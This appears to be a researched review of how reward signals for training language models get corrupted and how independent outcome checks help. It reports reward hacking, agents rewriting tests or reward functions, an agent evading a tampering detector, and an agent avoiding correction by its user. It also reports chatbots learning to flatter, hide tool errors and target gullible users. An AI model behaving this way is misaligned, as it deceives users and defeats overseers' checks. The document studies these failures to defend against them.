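# Independent outcome checks as a safeguard against a corrupted feedback channel

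## How a feedback channel becomes corrupted, and what an outcome check adds

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages of training an AI language model. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Often the score records approval, such as a user's thumbs-up or a grade from a second language model. Approval is easy to collect and covers tasks that have no answer key, but a model can learn to get approval without doing the task. An independent outcome check guards against this by testing the result itself, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key or running a program against hidden tests. Some developers use these checks to supplement approval scores and others use them instead, but many tasks have no such check.

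### From a score to a behaviour

The model being trained is usually called the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares the policy's answers to the same question. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and they differ because a language model picks each next word partly at random. A scorer gives every answer a number. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each number and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's "advantage". Training then makes the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes groups of 16 answers, 32 questions per training step, and 10,400 steps in one run.

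The algorithm uses only the scores, so whatever raises an answer's score above the others in its group becomes more common, whether that is a sound proof or a confident tone. Because only differences within the group count, if all 16 answers to a question earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

The feedback channel is the route by which approval or scores reach training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sources of reward into three. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, and a learned reward model predicts their preferences. In the second, a language model, called a judge, grades the answer, and its score serves as the reward. In the third, a program checks the result and assigns a verifiable reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Scores also differ in how often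 they arrive. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) separates a single score at the end of an answer from scores at the end of each reasoning step, which a process reward model supplies. Even a score at the end of an answer is still approval, not an outcome check, if a judge gives it because the answer seems convincing.

### How the score and the result come apart

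Reward hacking means raising the reward used in training while the result the designers wanted stays flat or gets worse. Some authors reserve the term for cases where the result gets worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues for including the flat case. In Wahi's example, an automated search revised a system's instructions, not its weights. One revision raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a case where the result got worse. Under a learned reward model for helpfulness, reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell.

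Neither case requires sabotage, only a scorer that sometimes accepts wrong or empty results. These false positives may be rare at first, but each one earns full reward, so training makes them more common and increases their contribution to the next update. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the conditions for this growth and then produce it in a small language model. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The scoring program checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint earned full marks. After 20 rounds of training, the program accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. A feedback channel can therefore be corrupted even when the reward is "verifiable" and computed by a program.

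Wang and colleagues order the ways a policy can exploit a score from shallow to deep, according to what it exploits. The shallowest methods use surface features such as length and flattery. Deeper methods use invented reasoning that leads to an acceptable answer, and then the particular blind spots of a judge. At the deepest level, the policy changes the environment in which the scoring happens, for example by rewriting the tests. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists three forms of such tampering: rewriting the reward function's code, manipulating its inputs, and influencing the users whose feedback trains a reward model. Because the list includes influencing users, it puts a chatbot that flatters its raters in the same category as an agent that edits its tests.

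### Three senses of "independent"

People call a check independent for three different reasons, and a check can have one of these properties without the others.

One thing an outcome check adds is outside information. A teacher who knows a book can tell that a pupil's report invented the ending, while a teacher who has only the report cannot, even after rereading it. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one world and some accepted answers are wrong in another, but the scorer behaves identically in both. The whole training record (prompts, answers, scores and the updates themselves) is then identical, so no monitor that uses only that record can distinguish the two worlds. More data from the same scorer does not help. The proof assumes that nothing in the record bears on correctness except the scorer's verdict. That assumption fails when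 a person who knows the subject reads the answers, because their knowledge provides outside information.

Independence can also mean that the policy cannot alter the check. An electricity company seals household meters because customers have a reason to turn back the dial. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when a learning agent has an incentive to interfere with its reward function or the inputs to it, and which designs remove that incentive. Keeping an answer key on a separate machine puts it out of a coding agent's reach, whereas the agent could alter a test file in the folder where it works, however good the tests are. It also matters whether the policy can read the check. Wahi points out that evaluation data can leak into a system even through summary scores, if developers keep choosing between versions based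 on them.

The third sense, different errors, is the easiest to overlook. Two bathroom scales from the same faulty batch will agree, and both will be two kilos out. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of bad answers. Only 1% of bad answers get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do if they make the same mistakes. In that case the second judge adds confidence without catching any more bad answers. Training makes this worse than the average figures suggest, because it steers the policy toward whatever both judges accept.

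Language models that check other language models are close to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more so among accurate models and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that mistakes grow more similar as capability rises, which weakens the case for juries of models. Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were also correlated with those of a different kind of grading model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tried probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its written verdict. When two overseers judged the same false claims, both were fooled 13.3% of the time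 with written verdicts and 9.1% with probes. The gain came from better accuracy, as the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts (0.28 against 0.25).

The agent can't tamper with a panel of judges on a locked server, but the judges may all share a blind spot. Unit tests may provide excellent outside information and still be stored in a file that the agent can overwrite.

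### Five ways to use a check

The most cautious way to use an outcome check is only to measure with it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge supplied the training reward, while a panel of three stronger models from different families graded the same answers without affecting training. The panel counted a criterion as met only when all three models agreed. An evaluator in this role is a gold evaluator, though the paper calls the panel a stronger reference and not ground truth. Because the panel's scores are kept out of the reward, training does not push the policy to exploit the panel's flaws. But measurement alone does not stop the policy from exploiting the training judge, and the exploit keeps earning reward until someone notices it in the results and intervenes.

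At the other extreme, the check replaces the feedback entirely. For mathematics, code and logic, *DeepSeek-R1* scored responses with answer keys and test cases. It avoided learned reward models, citing their susceptibility to reward hacking in large-scale training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the resulting model had weaknesses where no check applied. It mixed English and Chinese, was hard to read, and did less well at writing and open-ended questions.

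A developer can also apply the check to only a fraction of tasks. DeepSeek's later training divided tasks by type, using rules for reasoning problems and learned reward models for general requests. It confined the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer exposure risked reward hacking. Alternatively, a developer can audit at random, as Moya and colleagues did in the digit experiment. They checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for true correctness and used the results to push the policy away from false positives. Correctness reached 95.2%, against 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer. The experiment used one tiny model with one planted exploit, so the one-quarter figure may not generalize. Still, unlike dividing tasks by type, random auditing gives every kind of answer some chance of being inspected.

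The two remaining options combine the check and the feedback on the same answer. Training can add a bonus for correctness to the judge's score, or it can use a gate, which gives the feedback score only when the answer passes the check. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gates bug fixes by multiplying a pass-or-fail test result by a learned score for how human the fix looks, so a stylish fix that fails its tests gets zero. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) applies a gate to office work, after agents had saved plain text under a Word file extension and still received partial credit for the wording. *H²R* (2026) gates its reasoning scores in mathematics because 34.2% of incorrect responses received high reasoning scores without the gate.

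### Adding against gating, worked through

Suppose a policy can respond to a hard task in two ways. An honest attempt gets 0.6 from the judge and is correct one time in five, while a polished but empty answer gets 1.0 and is never correct. If the judge's score is the only reward, the empty answer gets the higher reward.

If a correct answer gets 1 point on top of the judge's score, the honest attempt, which is correct 20% of the time, averages 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The empty answer still scores higher, at 1.0. With a gate, an answer gets the point and the judge's score only if it is correct. The honest attempt then averages 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32, and the empty answer gets 0.

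The result for adding depends on how much the judge's score weighs against the point for correctness:

| Weight on judge's score | Added: honest | Added: empty | Gated: honest | Gated: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 |

Adding works here if the weight is below 0.5. In general, the weight must be below the honest attempt's success rate divided by the gap between the two judge scores, in this case 0.2 / 0.4. The success rate varies from task to task and changes during training, so the limit does too. With the same gap, the limit is 1.25 at a success rate of one in two and 0.125 at one in twenty, so a fixed weight can be safe on easy problems but too high on hard ones. The gate needs no such tuning, which is one reason Damani and colleagues give for multiplying.

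The relative weights of reward signals mattered in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. In *expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one is not always enough to keep training from favoring empty answers. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward with this property, in which a reward model's scores only order the answers within the correct group and within the incorrect group. The sum in the example also has the property at a weight of 1, since a correct honest attempt earns 1.6 and an empty answer earns 1.0. In a group of five honest answers, one of them correct, and three empty ones, the average reward is 0.875. The correct answer is well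 above that average, the empty answers are slightly above it, and the four honest failures, at 0.6, are below it. Unless the policy can learn what distinguished the one success, training on this group favors empty answers overall. The Qwen team also dropped questions on which its model had produced fewer than two correct answers, which keeps training away from the low success rates where this problem is worst.

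With a gate, the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every reward is zero. If an honest attempt succeeds one time in five, a group of 16 honest attempts contains no success only about 3% of the time, but at one in a hundred this happens about 85% of the time. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of failed training runs, recommends partial credit when reward is stuck at zero, and a gate once the policy starts to exploit a reward with several parts. In one of the runs it describes, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Gating also causes a problem if a judge can give negative marks, because a correct answer with a bad mark then earns less than a wrong answer, which earns zero. Damani and colleagues keep their learned score positive for this reason.

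A gate also depends entirely on the accuracy of its check. If the check in the example wrongly accepted more than 16% of empty answers, each earning 2 points, the empty answer would again score best on average. The gate for office files confirms only that the file is valid, so once the agent can produce a real Word document, only the judge's opinion of the text distinguishes good work from bad.

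## A formal model of corrupted reward

An independent check may cover only part of what the feedback scores. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) works out how much a check must cover to make up for a corrupted score, using a simplified learning agent. The model is older than today's language models, and some of its assumptions do not fit them, but it gives exact conditions under which outside information is enough to recover the true reward.

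### States, true reward and observed reward

The model starts from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. A Corrupt Reward Markov Decision Process adds a corruption function C, which takes a state s and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes:

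observed(s) = C(s, true(s))

In a sound state, C returns the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples of a corrupt state, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower, so C returns 1 whatever the true reward. C can also represent a bug in a scoring program or a supervisor whom the agent has deceived. These errors recur on every visit to the state, so averaging over many visits does not remove them as it would random noise.

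The paper measures an agent's performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than it would if it knew the true rewards and followed the best policy.

### Why observed reward alone is not enough

Suppose the robot can go to any of three rooms and stay there. It has visited each room many times and always observed the same rewards. Two different worlds fit what it has observed:

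| Room | Observed reward | True reward, world A | True reward, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In world A only the shower is corrupt. In world B the shower is the best room, and the sensors in the other two rooms report 1 minus the true reward. The robot's observations are identical in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, whatever its learning algorithm. It loses 0.8 per step if it stays in the shower in world A or in the kitchen in world B. By dividing its time equally between the two rooms, it can limit its average loss to 0.4 per step in either world, and no strategy can guarantee a lower loss.

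The paper's impossibility theorem generalizes this. It assumes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy, however long the agent learns. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is changed so that the agent observes the same rewards. Moya and colleagues use a similar pair of indistinguishable worlds in their proof about training records.

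The theorem makes the extreme assumption that reward can be corrupted in any way. Under that assumption, observed reward carries no information about true reward, and Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising. But it means that every defence against a corrupted channel depends on some assumption about the channel's errors.

Assuming that corruption is rare is not enough. The paper shows that even when the number of corrupt states is capped, good states are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there, an agent that maximizes observed reward has near-maximal regret in some environments (0.99 out of 1 with 100 potentially corrupt states). An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward does just as badly, because it settles on the state that looks best given its prior beliefs and observes nothing there that could correct it. In the house, knowing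 that at most one room is corrupt rules out world B, but the shower's true reward could still be anything from 0 to 1.

### Decoupled feedback

The robot learns about a room's reward only while it is in that room, so its only reading of the shower's reward comes from the sensor that the shower has broken. With decoupled feedback, the agent in each state also receives reports about other states. The paper assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, and that at most q states are corrupt. It also allows for a set of safe states, where every report is true.

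If the agent can travel between any two states, it can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time, provided that each state meets one of two conditions:

- At least one safe state provides reports about it.
- More than 2q states provide reports about it. At most q of these reports are wrong, so the majority is right.

Now suppose engineers certify the workshop as safe, and a supervisor there reports the reward for every room. The supervisor reports 0 for the shower in world A, so the robot goes to the kitchen, and 1 in world B, so the robot goes to the shower. The robot loses nothing in either world, so adding one safe observer reduces the unavoidable loss from 0.4 to zero.

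A majority vote also works when no room is certified, as long as at most one room is corrupt and every room provides reports on all three. In world A, the reports from the workshop and the kitchen both put the shower's reward at 0, outvoting the shower's own report of 1. If two rooms could be corrupt, the robot would need reports from at least five rooms.

The certified workshop helps only because it provides reports about the shower. A perfect sensor that measured only the workshop would not show the shower's value.

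Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition if there is any corruption, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state. Occasional careful evaluations by a person can meet the safe-observer condition if the agent receives them somewhere trusted, such as the lab. Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case, because actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

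### Randomizing among good-enough states

When no outside source is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest a weaker remedy called quantilizing. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot is equally likely to pick the kitchen or the shower. In world A, its true reward then averages 0.4, whereas maximizing observed reward would earn it 0.

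If good states are plentiful and a fraction f of all states is corrupt, a quantilizing agent with a suitable threshold keeps its average regret at or below 1 − (1 − √f)². This bound is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 at 1% and 0.53 at 10%. The paper's simulation used a grid of 25 tiles, one of them corrupt. With four good tiles, a standard learning algorithm averaged a true reward of about 0.01, and the quantilizing agent averaged 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agent averaged 0.05.

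Quantilization needs good high-scoring options to outnumber bad ones. That may not hold for a policy that can produce endless variations of an empty but pleasing answer. Adding some random choices to an ordinary agent is not a substitute, because if most actions lead to the corrupt state, the agent still spends most of its time there. The paper describes the general version of its quantilizing agent as unsuitable for practical use.

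A similar problem can arise with language models when a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, with a flawed reward model, true reward eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Selecting less aggressively, a method called hedging in the paper, reduced the problem.

### When the agent can change the reward process

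In the 2017 model, the robot can walk into the shower but cannot rewire the kitchen sensor. Everitt and colleagues remove this restriction in their later paper on reward tampering. They draw the task as a causal diagram and look for paths that run from the agent's actions, through the reward function or its inputs, to the reward. If no such path exists, the agent gains nothing by tampering, however capable it is.

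In the paper's running example, an agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles changes the function's settings. A standard agent makes both objects rewarding and collects both.

One remedy is to make the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function, so that changing the function later brings no benefit. But an agent that anticipates being corrected will then avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no incentive to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Another remedy is to treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward that the agent cannot influence. This gives the agent an incentive to seek better evidence, which is usually helpful but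 could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

An agent can also tamper with the inputs to its reward function, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. The paper's main remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

The authors acknowledge that none of these designs fixes a badly specified reward function. An agent with no incentive to alter the function can still earn high reward by exploiting the function's flaws.

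Language models have shown both problems in experiments. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of small safety tasks into text. In a tomato-watering task, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a true reward of 3.41. When they trained smaller models on tasks from the set, the gap between observed and true reward widened. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function, though less than 1% of the time. The review cautions that such training may not arise naturally.

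### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied decoupling to tampering. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training adjusts the probability of only the action it asked about.

Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next score. The agent currently does each half the time. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled approval, the agent presses the button on half of all steps, whichever action it asks about, so the average score for each action rises by 5, to 6 for working and 5 for pressing. This preserves the true difference of 1.

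Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to the score for every question. The corruption's contribution to the expected update is then its average multiplied by the average gradient of the log-probability of the action being asked about. That gradient averages zero because probabilities always sum to one. The contribution can be written as a product of two averages only because the agent draws its two actions independently.

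They tested the method in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples and the positions of movable blocks store its feedback:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

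Most of the improvement came from approval training, before decoupling was added. Approval training bases the reward for each action only on the supervisor's opinion of that action, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead for a chance to tamper. *MONA* (2025) builds on the same principle to prevent multi-step reward hacking, combining short-sighted optimization with an overseer's judgement of an action's long-term value.

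The detector's failure shows that a check can become unreliable when it is used as reward. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent was trained without it. An agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

The approval signal in these experiments was accurate by design, since it came from a network trained on the true rewards. The proof also fails if tampering raises approval more for questions about the tampering itself than for other questions. If the button adds 10 only to the answers to questions about pressing it, pressing scores higher than working once the agent presses more than one time in ten. The authors call such actions self-aggrandizing, and they consider their assumption too strong for many real settings.

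### Which assumptions fail for language models

Flattery is self-aggrandizing in this sense. A judge that overrates confident prose will do so whenever it is asked about confident prose, so separating the question from the action doesn't help. The 2017 theorem has the same limitation. It assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. That suits a broken sensor, but a judge's errors depend on the answer under review, so asking a similar judge elsewhere is likely to produce the same mistake.

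A majority vote requires that fewer than half the observers be wrong at once, but their errors need not be independent. A panel of nine can tolerate four wrong observers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language-model judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes, which amounts to adding a safe observer.

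When a model grades itself, the feedback channel and the outcome check overlap completely. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, used a small model's own grades as its reward for writing summaries. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under an external score. When the model still graded itself but the external score set the reward, its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, down from 0.92, so they were still a poor check even without the incentive to inflate them.

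The theorem also assumes that the agent can visit every state. A language model can write far more answers than any training run will sample, so what it learns from checked answers has to generalize to unchecked ones, a case that Everitt and colleagues leave open.

The agent in the theorem works out which reports to trust, whereas GRPO reinforces whatever scored well. The cross-checking therefore has to happen before the score reaches training. If a language model does the checking, it may reject honest scores. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026), models played a simple game in which they had to decide whether a scorekeeper was honest, and each prompt included one verified result that settled the question. A model with 72 billion parameters caught every lying scorekeeper, but it called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed.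 The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so a model that reasons first might do better.

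## Training on people's approval, before and after the result is known

In the formal model, a trusted observer outside the shower was enough to expose its broken sensor. A person who rates a chatbot rarely has such an outside view. They rate during the conversation, usually before acting on the advice, and much of what they know about the result comes from the chatbot. Developers still have reasons to train on these ratings. Users supply them for free, satisfied users are good for business, and the ratings could help a chatbot adapt to each person.

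### What simulated users taught a chatbot

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a chatbot learns when users' ratings are its only reward. The study simulated the users, because releasing worse and worse chatbots to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In three of the four settings, the same model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In the fourth, where the user asks for advice, GPT-4o-mini played the user.

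| Setting | Situation | What raised the rating | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encouragement | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | No mention of the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Trying it, because the simulated user then enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
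| Politics | A user's question reveals their opinions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training method was a repeated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Many methods need pairs of replies to the same message, but KTO learns from single replies marked good or bad, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In each round, the policy generated a new batch of conversations. Training used the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and the updated policy generated the next batch. Because the cutoff is relative, every round has a top sixteenth to imitate even if all the replies are harmless, so a slightly more indulgent reply can set the direction of training.

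Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asks for approval to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained policy praises the plan and explains how to keep the inventory in order so that nobody notices. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful under the same training. Williams and colleagues trained until the ratings stopped rising and then evaluated the version with the highest ratings, as a developer probably would.

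Because the users were simulated, these results are limited evidence about real users. The tool in the booking setting always failed, and the paper calls it unrealistic that harmful actions lead to better ratings later in the conversation. It argues only that some real users will sometimes give ratings like these, so the next question is how many such users are needed to produce the same results.

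### A vulnerable minority

Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded the policy for encouraging their habit, and the others rewarded it for sound advice. The policy could see background notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their habits while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

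The policy learned to distinguish gameable users from the others even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one variation, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the policy learned to use the colour. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the policy had to distinguish them from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

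Gupta (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback*, a theoretical note, calculates how large a gameable minority must be before manipulation pays. Suppose the policy gives everyone the same reply. An honest reply is worth h to users on average. A manipulative one is worth m to ordinary users, who rate it accurately, but gameable users give it a rating of g. The manipulative reply gets the higher average rating if the gameable share of users is above

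(h − m) / (g − m)

With h = 0.7, m = 0.2 and g = 1, the threshold is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. Lowering it to 2% would require m to be about 0.694, which would make the manipulative reply almost as good as the honest one for ordinary users. Gupta offers the formula as an explanation of the 2% result, but encouragement to steal is much worse than honest advice, so m should be well below 0.694.

Another of Gupta's results explains it better. A policy that recognizes gameable users can manipulate only those users. If each reply is rated only by the person who received it, as with ordinary thumbs-up data, the threshold drops to zero and any gameable minority is worth targeting. This also fits the experiment with identical opening messages, where the policy mistook some gameable users for non-gameable ones and vice versa because it could not reliably tell them apart.

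In Gupta's remedy, a fresh sample of simulated users, drawn from the whole population, rates every candidate reply. Training then discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest. This preserves the replies' true ranking if the gap in quality between them is large enough and the gameable share of users is smaller than the share discarded at each end. But if a reply seriously harms 2% of users and pleases the others, the discarded ratings may be the only evidence of the harm.

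Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect afterwards. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Scores often barely changed even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2% were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

### Why a second opinion was not enough

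Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. One was to mix ordinary safety-training data into every round. Even when that data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the models' scores on the public tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The other was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed it from training if the chatbot's behaviour seemed harmful. The researchers tried versions with a general instruction, a written list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. The veto often reduced harm, but no version was best across all four settings.

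Using a veto model backfired in the booking setting. The policy stopped lying about successful bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The veto model had access to the tool's error messages, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but many of the conversations it approved still contained this subtler steering.

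The failure was different in therapy talk and politics, where the veto model removed most of the clearly harmful conversations and left mostly borderline ones. The policy still learned harmful behaviour from those. A filter that judges each conversation separately can approve every step of a gradual drift towards harmful behaviour.

The veto model and the simulated user both judged a conversation. A check of the result would compare the reservation system's records with what the user believed at the end. Testing for a completed booking would not have worked, because the tool always failed and every reply would have scored zero. The check would have to test whether the user learned that the booking had failed. A considerate-sounding reply about the weather would fail that test. Therapy conversations have no such records, since the result is what happens in the user's life over the following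 months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed chatbot failed in a similar way in 2025. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

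Before the release, scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations were generally fine, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers and later called this the wrong decision.

The live trial was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between versions, and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to please its users will do well on these measures, so the trial and the new reward were likely to be wrong in the same ways. The testers' unease came from outside this user feedback, but OpenAI had no number to weigh against the trial's results.

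The effect of the ratings can't be isolated in this episode because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI tentatively blamed the combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. It added that memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, similar notes about users made targeting possible.

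OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the trial data looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. These are all checks on the finished model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but none of the promised changes would make the training reward depend on how the model's advice turned out.

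### Approval measured against correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how often real people approve of wrong answers, which neither simulated users nor OpenAI's account can show. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training on people's preferences. The researchers chose two tasks with known answers and had people judge a model's output before and after training. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a solution that the researchers could run against an average of 34 tests.

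For reading, the reward came from a reward model trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This is technically an outcome check, but the researchers designed it to imitate approval by evaluators, who in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests of their own. In the evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program. They did not know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

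| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate in the last column only from questions that both versions of the model answered wrongly, so an increase means that the wrong answers became more convincing. In the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. In the programming task, it wrote tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator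 wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to spot.

The researchers also trained models that were rewarded only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the approval-like rewards. In the reading task, evaluators often found these models' arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, because the reward had not encouraged good explanations.

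In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, one of whom also co-led the study with simulated users, found serious problems in the original paper's code. The training program had cut the reading passages so short that, for 86–88% of questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to find the answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Because the policy usually could not find the correct answer and the reward models could not recognize it, training could improve little except the policy's arguments. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model settled on either A or B and gave that letter about 98% of the time.

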